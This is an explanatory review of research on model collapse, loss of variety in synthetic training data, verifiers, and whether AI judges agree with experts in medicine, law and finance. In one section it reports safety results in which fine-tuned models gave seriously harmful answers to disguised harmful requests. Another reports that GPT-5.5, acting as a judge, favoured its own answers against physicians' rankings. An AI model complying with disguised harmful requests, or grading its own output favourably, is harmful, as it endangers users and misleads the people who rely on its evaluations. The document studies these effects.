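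In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) studied accumulation under maximum likelihood, where each round adds n synthetic examples to the pool, so the real share after T rounds is only 1/T. They proved that the model stays close to the truth even as this share approaches zero, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. For this to hold, n has to grow with T, but only as fast as a power of log T.

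The proof assumes that a small change in the model's parameters causes only a small change in its output distribution. It also assumes that the data contain enough information to tell nearby parameter settings apart, and that any output possible under one setting is possible under all of them. Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly meet these conditions, at least approximately, but they don't prove this for a working language model.

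Without such conditions, accumulation can fail almost at once. In one of their examples, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model can also place a little probability between 2 and 3, including a spike that becomes extremely narrow as its weight grows. The first fit is nearly perfect but mistakenly puts a tiny weight between 2 and 3. In roughly one run in five, at least one of the next n synthetic points lands there. The second fit then places a narrow spike on that point, because this makes the data look far more probable, and ends up far from the truth even though all the real data are still in the pool. The example is artificial, as they acknowledge, but it shows that keeping the original data is not always enough.

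### One word for several problems

These papers disagree partly because they mean different things by collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, shrinking variance, the loss of rare data and the appearance of invented data. Two groups even disagreed about the same plot, which showed an image model's error doubling by the fifth round and then levelling off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser's group disagreed because the error had stopped rising.

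Under Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition, an error that settles at 1.64 times its starting value does not count as model collapse, though a hospital that had been using the first model would probably find that increase unacceptable. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic set-ups, especially deleting old data, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously.

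A developer can avoid the argument over definitions by tracking several measures. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list a drop in the number of distinct phrases and worse performance on rare subjects as early signs of collapse. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, represent the meaning of each output as a list of numbers, then measure how many directions these lists vary in. Their method needs only the model's output, so a firm could use it on a commercial model too.

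### What a verifier changes

Nobody checks the synthetic data in the loops described so far. A verifier is anything that checks an answer against something outside the generator. Adding one can make repeated training reduce an error instead of preserving it.

Suppose a model's estimates for a type of insurance claim average $1,000 too high, with a standard deviation of $10,000. A verifier that has the correct value accepts estimates within $10,000 of it, which is about 68% of them. It rejects more overestimates than underestimates, so the accepted estimates average about $290 too high. If the next model learns that average but its estimates keep the original $10,000 standard deviation, a second round of filtering cuts the average error to about $85, and a third to about $25.

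Sheen and Zhou prove a general version of this for linear regression. Each round removes a roughly constant fraction of the initial error when the verifier is strict relative to the scatter of the answers, but the error persists when the verifier is lenient. In the insurance example, a verifier that accepts anything within $30,000 would leave 97% of the error after one round.

This verifier needs access to the correct value, which is the source of the new information. If it values claims $500 too high, the model's valuations also settle at $500 too high after repeated training, consistent with the earlier finding that models move toward a biased verifier's errors.

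Imperfect verifiers can still help. Sheen and Zhou report that Feng and colleagues (2025) worked out when a verifier is good enough, based on how often it accepts correct and incorrect labels. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and a judge model accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then about 82% of the accepted answers are correct. If the next model matches that accuracy and the judge's acceptance rates stay the same, about 93% of the answers accepted in the next round are correct.

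The rates probably wouldn't stay the same, though. The wrong answers that survive the first round are the ones the judge failed to recognise, so the judge is likely to accept more than 30% of the mistakes in the next round.

### Filtering with narrow local data

Verification can also worsen the loss of variety. In a June 2026 study, Qiao and colleagues examined organisations such as hospitals and banks that can't pool their records. Each one checks synthetic data against its own small, unrepresentative collection, so it accepts examples that resemble its records and rejects valid examples of cases it has rarely seen.

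They proved that this filtering can cause collapse even when data accumulate. In their Gaussian model, each round keeps only the synthetic points nearest to a local target and adds them to the pool. The mean moves to the target and the variance falls to zero, roughly as a power of the number of rounds. In a simple version, the target is already at the centre, data are plentiful, and each round keeps the nearest quarter of the points. After ten rounds, about 10% of the variance is left, even though the original data are still in the pool.

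The image experiments started with a strong generator trained on 50,000 pictures. The real pictures were divided unevenly among ten organisations, which kept them as local references and out of the training pool. In each round, a filter kept a quarter of the generated images. The table gives recall after ten rounds. Recall measures how much of the variety in the real pictures the generated images cover. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain pictures of animals and vehicles, and CelebA contains faces.

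| Selection method | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Cluster centres (K-means) | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Nearest to the local average | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Matching the local spread | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Shared reference, version I | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Shared reference, version II | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The results support a shared reference more clearly than they support the warning about local filters. Compared with random selection, local filtering reduced variety on CIFAR-10 but not on STL-10, and it increased variety considerably on CelebA. The shared references did best on all three datasets. The organisations build a shared reference by exchanging artificial points that lie between their datasets, without exchanging the records. This doesn't guarantee privacy, but Qiao and colleagues say developers can add differential privacy.

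Narrowing isn't always harmful. A law firm that wants a model to draft in its own style has good reason to reject clauses in another firm's style. Narrowing is dangerous when it removes cases that an organization will face but has seldom recorded. For example, a hospital that has treated only two patients with a rare disease could filter out accurate synthetic descriptions of it because they look unlike its other records.

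Model-made labels can also lead a developer to discard the wrong information before training begins. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, used a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene-activity measurements. In each round, a model labelled the data for the next round, and a screening step used those labels to choose which measurements to keep. The selection drifted away from the one made with real labels, and models restricted to the drifted selection predicted worse even after retraining on real labels. Keeping real labels on a fixed share of the data reduced the problem. Accumulating data helped only if the combined labels still ranked the relevant measurements above the others.

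### Repeated instruction tuning

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) studies a setting closer to chatbot fine-tuning than the experiments on images and gene measurements. In each round, the models wrote new questions, and a stronger outside model checked and standardised the answers. Each round added this material to a verified starting set and restarted training from the same base model, so errors could accumulate in the data but not directly in the model's parameters.

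Researchers tagged each question with the skills it needed and used a statistical method from educational testing to estimate which skills a model had mastered. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on accumulated synthetic data got better at some kinds of school mathematics problem that it already handled well, such as those about money, but worse at some it had struggled with, including algebra and scheduling. One likely reason is that a model that invents its own questions tends to write about what it already does well.

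Their remedy, KITE, prompts the model to write questions about its weak skills and raises the probability of less likely words to make the questions more varied. The model then answers each question several times, and KITE keeps the questions on which the plausible answers disagree moderately. The table shows average scores on four tests of mathematics, science and general academic knowledge.

| Training data | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
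|---|---|---|
| None (the initial model) | 71.10 | 59.54 |
| Human data | 71.92 | 60.70 |
| Self-Instruct | 71.45 | 60.04 |
| KITE | 72.86 | 61.52 |

Even Wang and colleagues' Self-Instruct left both models slightly better on average than they began, so neither collapsed in the everyday sense of the word. The decline in weak skills, which these averages conceal, is more worrying. KITE beat human data by less than one point, on questions with answers that a strong model could check. Contract writing has no such answers to check against, and a developer may not know which skills to list.

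### How closely real fine-tuning resembles the loop

Most firms that fine-tune a model never create a long loop. Luo and colleagues note that other studies of synthetic data often use a stronger outside model and a single round of training. The German law and Con Edison projects each generated and filtered one set of synthetic data, and Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model went through two rounds. In the Gaussian example, two rounds with 10,000 examples each remove about 0.02% of the variance. A single round can reduce variety much more than this, but for reasons other than repeated sampling.

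A teacher model that doesn't change can also prevent collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents models and data sources as a graph, with an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it. For the statistical models studied, a model's error stays under control if every model that feeds into it gets information, directly or indirectly, from a stable source. An unchanging teacher counts as stable, so a student can learn entirely from its synthetic answers without collapsing. But a stable source doesn't protect a model that also learns from an unstable one. In one of the paper's diagrams, a model collapses because one of its two sources trains only on its own output.

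Training with a frozen teacher can be stable and still reproduce errors, because the teacher passes on the same mistakes however long training lasts. Xie and Hu treat this inheritance as separate from collapse because it takes only one round.

A firm could nevertheless create a loop by accident. Suppose its model drafts contracts, lawyers sign most of them with few changes, and the signed contracts go into the archive. Two years later the firm trains a new model on the archive. If it uses the whole archive, model-written text accumulates alongside the original data, but if it uses only the last two years because older contracts look out of date, model-written text mostly replaces the original data. The lawyers act as verifiers only if they edit the drafts carefully.

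Buying human data doesn't necessarily solve this. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that some annotations from crowdworkers already contain AI output. A firm that pays people for new data would have to check that they wrote it themselves.

### Real text and human labels do different jobs

The research on collapse supports keeping real data, which is different from hiring people to rank answers. Shumailov and colleagues call for continued access to the original data source and to new text that models didn't write. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list adding new real data and having people filter synthetic data as separate questions for future work.

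Real text can restore cases that a model has almost stopped producing. If a firm's model rarely writes clauses for nuclear suppliers anymore, one old contract can supply an example. Preference labels are a poor way to fix this because the labeler only chooses between drafts the model has already written. If the clause appears in 1 draft in 10,000, a lawyer comparing random pairs would see it about once in 5,000 comparisons. At $50 per comparison, seeing it once would cost about $250,000. Ranking can even reduce variety further. Qiao and colleagues cite theoretical work in which repeated selection by human preference shrinks the variance, much as local filtering does.

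Human labels correct a model's standard of quality better than additional archive documents do. Training on more of a law firm's archive teaches the model to reproduce outdated rules and hurried compromises along with the firm's best work, whereas a lawyer's labels can separate them.

A lawyer can also supply missing cases directly, either by writing a prompt that asks for a nuclear supplier's contract or by drafting the clause. Firms will need this most for situations that no document covers yet, such as a new regulation. Where records do exist, the risk of collapse is mainly a reason to archive carefully, which means keeping the older contracts, adding new ones that people wrote, and marking which drafts came from a model.

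## Loss of variety in fine-tuning data

Synthetic data can lose variety in a single round of generation and training. Suppose a generator has learned from public contracts that sellers limit their liability in three ways, which appear in 60%, 30% and 10% of cases, and that one word determines which way it writes. Developers often generate text at a temperature below 1. At temperature T, the generator raises the probability of each possible word to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. At 0.7, the three shares become 69%, 26% and 5%. The rarest way has lost nearly half its share before training begins, and a model that imitates the data will reproduce the new proportions.

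Most generators have also been through training that narrowed their own output. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured this in Olmo 3, whose developers published a copy of the model after every training stage. In one line of Olmo models, a single stage of supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked answers from two teacher models removed 62% of the original model's variety of meaning, averaged over 15 tasks.

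Some of that loss is welcome. The original model solved only 56% of a set of school mathematics problems, so part of its variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the lost variety on one programming test, but 83% on a test of following precise instructions. A law firm would likewise benefit from losing invalid clauses, but not from losing valid alternatives that its clients sometimes need.

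### Wording, meaning and coverage

Researchers measure variety in several ways, and the results can conflict.

| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct phrases | Counts the different sequences of one to five words in a set of answers, with a correction for length | Paraphrase: one idea in many wordings counts as varied |
| Distance between embeddings | A model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is the average distance between pairs of lists | Small details that change the outcome, such as a sum of money |
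| Coverage of task types | Compares the kinds of case in the data with a list of the kinds that occur in practice | Kinds of case that nobody put on the list, and errors within the examples |

Embedding distance is usually 1 minus the cosine similarity of the lists of numbers that represent two texts. It is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and about 1 when the texts are unrelated. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests of story writing, the stories became more varied in wording but more similar in content, as the two-teacher line's distinct-phrase score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 and its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

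Coverage can be poor even when the other two scores are good. According to the LessWrong post *training language models for controlled stochasticity*, four cities make up 75% of the answers when Google's Gemma 3 names cities. A thousand stories set in those four cities could still have different plots and few sentences in common.

In medicine, coverage can be the only kind of variety that matters. Suppose a hospital wants a model to help triage nurses spot possible heart attacks, and a generator writes 10,000 cases to train it. The patients have different jobs and describe their pain in different words, but nearly all of them have crushing chest pain that spreads to the left arm. Some people, especially older patients and those with diabetes, have heart attacks without chest pain and report only nausea or breathlessness. If the data contain no such cases, nurses using the model may leave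 these patients in the waiting room. Another thousand descriptions of chest pain would raise the distinct-phrase score but wouldn't help the model recognize these patients. A set of 500 cases written in the same terse hospital style would be more useful if it included heart attacks without chest pain.

### One generator, four generators and human answers

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared human and synthetic answers to the same questions. The questions came from Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 questions with human-written answers. For one synthetic version, a Llama 3.1 model answered every question. For another, four models from different developers each answered some of the questions. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on each version.

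The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, with generators of about the same size. The first row gives the perplexity of each trained model's answers, measured with the original Llama, so a lower number means more predictable answers. Wording variety is scored from 0 to 100.

| Measure | No fine-tuning | One generator | Four generators | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the model's own answers | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.38 | 2.68 |
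| Perplexity on human-written answers | 8.33 | 11.04 | 6.88 | 4.34 |
| Wording variety within an answer | 75.1 | 73.1 | 75.5 | 76.6 |
| Wording variety across answers | 55.1 | 53.7 | 53.0 | 52.1 |
| Variety of meaning (embedding distance) | 0.955 | 0.957 | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Seriously harmful answers to plain harmful requests | 1.3% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 47.2% |
| Seriously harmful answers to disguised requests | 38.0% | 66.3% | 59.4% | 54.5% |
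| Preference for Llama's summaries when judging | 0.258 | 0.193 | 0.159 | −0.013 |

Training on answers from one generator made the model's own answers slightly more predictable and left it worse at predicting human text. Training on answers from four generators made its answers less predictable and improved its prediction of human text, and training on human answers did both to a much greater degree. The evidence on variety itself is weaker. Differences in the variety of meaning were not statistically significant, and wording variety across answers was generally lowest after training on human data. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Llama with generators of similar size, where wording variety scored 55.1 with one generator, 58.9 with four and 61.5 with human answers.

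The single generator was always a Llama model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using several generators from the effect of training Llama on data from other model families. Answers from Qwen alone might have increased the variety of Llama's output as much as a mixture did. Schaffelder and Gatt also acknowledge that mixing generators changes the style of the answers and the safety training behind them, as well as their variety.

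Training on human data reduced safety on plain requests the most. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that human answers changed the model's earlier behavior the most, including its tendency to refuse, though its harmful answers were often of poor quality. Mixing generators had no consistent effect on safety. With small generators, the 70-billion-parameter Llama gave seriously harmful answers to 64% of disguised requests after training on one source and 40% after training on four. With the largest generators, the rate was 30% after training on one source and 51% after training on four. A Llama model graded all of these answers, so the exact percentages may be imprecise.

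The last row of the table matters to a firm that uses its fine-tuned model as a judge. It shows how much more probability the model gave to Llama's summaries than to other summaries, so zero means no preference. Human data removed almost all of this preference in the smaller model. However, that model then chose each source's summaries about half the time, as would a judge that could no longer tell good summaries from bad ones.

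### Similar answers from different models

Mixing generators adds little variety if they all give the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from chatbot users and collected 50 answers per request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching".

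Jiang and colleagues also took 1,250 answers to each request, written by 25 of the models, and looked at the 50 most similar. On average, those 50 came from about eight different models. The researchers could not establish the cause, but they suggest that developers may share data sources or train on one another's output. They warn that a group of models may not provide real variety if the models were trained similarly.

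Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these similarity scores exaggerate the problem. The original study compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which were only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. The answers therefore still converge, but less than the original comparison implied.

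The lack of variety is clearest in the study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90% of the answers from 43 of the original models and in 81% of those from 15 newer ones. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be accurately reflecting how people write, but neither team had a set of human answers to check this against. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that language models had written most of what the crowdworkers submitted.

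For a developer, this dispute matters less than the fact that mixing data from several generators only averages their rates. If four generators each choose the river 80% of the time, the river also makes up 80% of an equal mixture of their answers. Suppose three generators describe a painless heart attack in 0.1% of their cases and a fourth does so in 4%. An equal mixture contains about 1.1%, which is better than the first three but much worse than the fourth alone. A hospital would do better to compare generators on the cases it cares about than to assume that four are safer than one.

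### Human rankings narrow output too

Training on human rankings can also reduce variety, which weakens the case for human feedback. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence of this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first on example summaries and then by RLHF, using about 64,000 human comparisons. After each stage, they sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

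After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. A third measure, which counts how often answers contradict one another, showed no meaningful difference. Initial tests on general instructions also showed no meaningful difference, perhaps because the measures suit short texts better than long ones.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) traces part of the loss of variety to annotators' preference for typical answers. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. In 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct, annotators tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The paper measured how typical an answer was by its probability under a base model, one that has only learned to predict text, and the result held with two different base models.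 Typical answers may also be clearer, so some of this preference may not be bias.

Their model of the effect adds a bonus for typicality to the reward:

reward = true quality + α × ln(probability under the base model)

If β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the base model, then among equally good answers the ideal result of training is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

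If α equals β, the exponent is 2. When the three ways of limiting liability are equally good, their shares then change from 60%, 30% and 10% to 78%, 20% and 2%. The annotators' mild preference for the familiar breaks the tie in favour of the most common form every time.

The formula implies that a stronger penalty preserves more variety, but when Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty, the summaries of each post became less varied. The formula describes the ideal end point of training, which a real run may not reach, so it is better evidence of the direction of the annotators' influence than of its size.

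AI preference labels can also reduce variety. A second line of Olmo models was trained on a broader set of answers and then went through direct preference optimisation on data that included pairs judged by GPT models. According to Karouzos and colleagues, that step removed another 23% of the original model's variety. The two-teacher line lost only 4% at the same step because it had so little variety left. This may explain why researchers disagree about which stage causes the loss. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), for instance, cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety but preference training destroyed it.

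A developer who replaces human rankings with AI rankings therefore exchanges one narrowing process for another. AI judges may prefer predictable text more strongly than people do. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues in which judge models scored such text higher than human raters did. The paper's own experiment found little sign that this preference strengthens as models' own writing becomes more predictable. Two families of 7-billion-parameter models wrote increasingly predictable stories over the course of training, but their estimated preference for the more predictable of two stories grew by less than one percentage point, and the data make growth of more than about five points unlikely. However, the test used only ten story prompts, and training did make the judges more sensitive to length and order.

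The effect on variety also depends on what kind of work people do. The answers people wrote for Dolly made Llama's output less predictable, but in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people's choices between existing summaries made the output more uniform.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Banerjee and colleagues used personas, a popular way to vary prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tested a single persona, a poet known for startling imagery, on 15 models and 12 topics. Each model's answers became more varied in meaning, with the effective number of directions in their embeddings rising from 17 to 29. The number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Among answers that a labelling model could classify, the share built on the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%.

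That persona changed the style of the answer. A persona that changes the facts should improve coverage more. For example, "a 74-year-old woman with diabetes who feels sick" leads to a different medical case, while "a poet" mostly changes the description. Someone still has to make sure that the collection of personas includes such patients.

Zhang and colleagues propose a prompt that asks for five answers at once, each with its probability. The developer can also ask for answers with a probability below 10%, which pushes the model toward less common ones. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in meaning as an ordinary prompt. Another test, which comes closer to measuring coverage, repeatedly asked models to name an American state. With an ordinary prompt, they kept returning to a few, such as California and Texas. With the new prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated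 probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of public text. A hospital would need the probabilities to match its own patients rather than public text.

For supervised fine-tuning, Karouzos and colleagues advise against relying on one or two teachers when variety matters. Results from their second Olmo line partly support this. Training the two-teacher model further on broader data raised the share of the original variety it kept from 38% to 62%. But after preference training and reinforcement learning, the second line kept only 34%, compared with 38% for the two-teacher line, which suggests that later training can undo the benefit of more generators.

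Seeding means putting a real document into each prompt and having the generator write variations on it. It controls coverage more directly because the developer decides how many examples come from each document. Suppose a hospital has records of 300 heart attacks, 20 of them painless. Generating five synthetic cases from each record gives 1,500 cases, of which 100 are painless if the generator preserves the facts in each record. The evidence for seeding is indirect. EntiGraph and the German law project both started from real texts and improved accuracy, but neither result isolates seeding's effect on variety. Real records also have gaps, so the 300 wouldn't include a heart attack that doctors misdiagnosed as indigestion.

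A developer can also generate rare cases more often than they occur naturally. KITE did something similar for a model's weak skills, with modest gains. The hospital might make a third of its synthetic cases painless so that the model learns to recognise them. The model may then greatly overestimate how common painless heart attacks are, so the hospital would need to test it on a realistic mix of patients. The generator is also most likely to make mistakes in cases that were rare in its training data, and generating more of those cases multiplies the mistakes. A cardiologist's time would therefore be better spent listing the unusual presentations and checking the cases written for them than reading a random sample, nearly all of which would describe chest pain.

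## How closely AI judges agree with experts

A hospital that can't spare a cardiologist to check its synthetic cases could use a judge model instead. Most of the evidence on judge models so far comes from everyday chat and Reddit posts, which any careful reader can evaluate. Researchers have also compared judge models with specialists in medicine, law and finance. Agreement ranged from none to slightly more than two specialists have with each other.

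### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which a judge and an expert reach the same verdict. It is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a doctor and a judge model each read the same 100 answers to patients' questions, and each marks 90 as complete and 10 as incomplete. They agree that 82 are complete and 2 are incomplete, so raw agreement is 84%, but the judge identified only 2 of the 10 answers the doctor marked incomplete.

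Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the doctor and the judge each marked 90% of answers complete at random, both would choose "complete" in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and "incomplete" in 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Chance agreement is therefore 82%. With observed agreement of 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each had marked half the answers complete, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.68. For scales with several levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement.

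Rank correlation compares the order in which a judge and the experts place several AI systems. One version, Kendall's tau, looks at every pair of systems:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If a judge ranks four systems and reverses one of the six pairs in the experts' ranking, Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Tau averages 0 for unrelated rankings and is −1 for a complete reversal. Rank correlation is useful for choosing between models, but a firm that trains on a judge's labels needs the judge to agree with experts on individual answers. That agreement can be poor even when the ranking is right, because errors on single answers tend to average out over hundreds of answers.

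### Two experts as the yardstick

Experts disagree with one another, so no AI judge can match all of them. A judge's agreement with experts should be compared with how often two experts agree, which varies a lot with the material. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that several language models had labelled the same way, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. A judge that matched an expert in 65% of cases would be doing badly on the first set of texts and well on the second.

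An AI judge can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being more expert than they are. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people with advanced degrees to compare research reports that an AI system had written about machine learning. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual participants 68% of the time, and the participants agreed with each other 58% of the time. Suppose each participant picks the majority's choice 70% of the time. Two participants then agree in 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²), but a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with each of them in 70%. GPT-5.5's advantage could therefore come from picking the majority's choice more consistently than one person does. It could also be chance, since the test used only ten pairs of reports and the margin of error for the 68% figure ran from 54% to 80%.

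In medicine, too, how closely AI judges agree with experts depends on how much the experts agree with each other. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies published between 2023 and 2026. Agreement between AI judges and people was 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks, such as checking clinical documentation, but only 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. These ranges combine different measures, so they show a tendency rather than an exact gap.

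Agreement drops on complex reasoning partly because clinicians disagree with one another. In MedHELM, a large set of medical tests, a panel of models scored 0.47 on a measure of agreement with clinicians, while the clinicians scored 0.43 with one another. Many of the other studies offer weaker evidence. Thirteen of the 49 used no human validators, and the rest used a median of three. Thirty-six did not test their judges for bias.

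### Real clinical questions

AI judges did worse in a much larger comparison from June 2026. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, an AI reference tool for doctors, in a single week. OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the questions. Then 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons between pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written each answer. In each comparison, they rated accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

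The three general models then judged the same pairs, with a one-line question for each of the five qualities. The table gives each judge's average tau with the physicians. Six pairs of systems and five qualities make 30 orderings. The last column shows how many of these each judge reversed, calculated from its average tau and assuming no ties. Guessing would reverse about 15.

| Judge | Average tau | Orderings reversed, out of 30 |
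|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 8 |
| The three combined | −0.07 | 16 |

With so few systems, these correlations are unstable. Reversing one pair of systems on one quality changes the average correlation by 0.07, so Gemini's lead over Claude is equivalent to three such reversals. The physicians' ranking was also uncertain in places. On accuracy, Claude lost 1.5 percentage points more comparisons than it won and Gemini lost 2.1 points more, each with a margin of error of about eight points, so another group of physicians could easily have reversed their order.

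GPT-5.5's low score is harder to attribute to chance. The physicians ranked its answers last on all five qualities, by statistically significant margins, but as a judge it favoured its own answers, particularly on accuracy and clinical usefulness. Length may explain part of this disagreement, because GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and complete.

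Feng and colleagues say that the judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was the best system, but there were exceptions. GPT-5.5 reversed 18 of the physicians' 30 orderings, and the combined panel reversed 16. Only 15 of the orderings don't involve OpenEvidence, so both must have placed another system above it on at least one quality.

The physicians agreed only weakly about individual answers. Two physicians who rated the same pair came within one point of each other on a five-point scale about 75% of the time, compared with the 52% expected from random ratings. Their weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and 0.09 for ease of checking. The study doesn't establish whether a judge agrees with a physician less often than a second physician would, because it compares judges with physicians on rankings but physicians with each other on individual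 ratings.

OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the respondents. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the survey. The authors don't work for the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The test may understate what judges can do, because every judge graded its own answers alongside others and had its reasoning set to a minimum. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

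### Expert-written criteria in law and finance

AI judges did much better in a November 2025 study that gave them detailed criteria. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 lawyers and finance professionals to build *PRBench* for Scale AI, a company that sells training data. These professionals wrote 1,100 tasks based on their own work, each with 10 to 30 weighted criteria. Each criterion had to be a single true-or-false statement that included everything a grader needed to apply it.

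For 101 of the tasks, two experts and three judge models marked whether answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion. The table shows the judge models' average agreement with the experts. Macro F1 is an accuracy score that weights the two possible verdicts equally.

| Grader | Kappa with experts | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
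| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

Two of the judges matched the experts about as well as the experts matched each other, and the third came close. Newer models may do slightly better. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a panel of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro had an average kappa of 0.69 with three finance experts on 4,052 checks, compared with 0.62 among the experts themselves. A smaller model can also be good enough. In *LexRubric* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B agreed with three legal experts on 79% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.59.

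This kind of agreement provides little evidence of an AI judge's knowledge of law. One of PRBench's sample criteria deducts points if an answer discusses a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question. The expert who wrote the criterion had already determined that the section was irrelevant, so the judge only had to check whether the answer discussed it.

### Missing information in medical answers

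Judges have more trouble when they must work out what an answer should have included. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges could spot medical answers that leave out something a patient needs to know. The judges were Llama 3.3-70B, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini. The scoring methods were a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on potential harm, and a checklist for each question.

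Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen complete answer a better score than a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work. When shown graded examples, the judges marked more answers as incomplete but were no better at identifying the incomplete ones.

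The low scores are most convincing on MedExpert, a set of 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, because clinicians marked the omissions in each answer and how harmful they were. No judge scored above 0.56 on this set. In the other dataset, drawn from OpenAI's HealthBench, clinicians wrote the criteria, but GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer met them. Judges that used the same criteria scored 0.85 to 0.93, but DeLucia and colleagues excluded this result because it mostly showed one model agreeing with another.

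Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons often differed. They gave the same main reason in 24.6% of these cases, partly overlapping reasons in 45.2% and entirely different ones in 30.2%. For example, in response to an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician noted the lack of a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge listed missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. GPT-5 Mini sorted the reasons into these groups, so the percentages are approximate.

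This difference matters for training, and a single-word verdict can hide it. If a developer had a model rewrite its answers to fix the omissions a judge identified, the new answers might include advice about pre-eclampsia but still lack the warning about falling weights.

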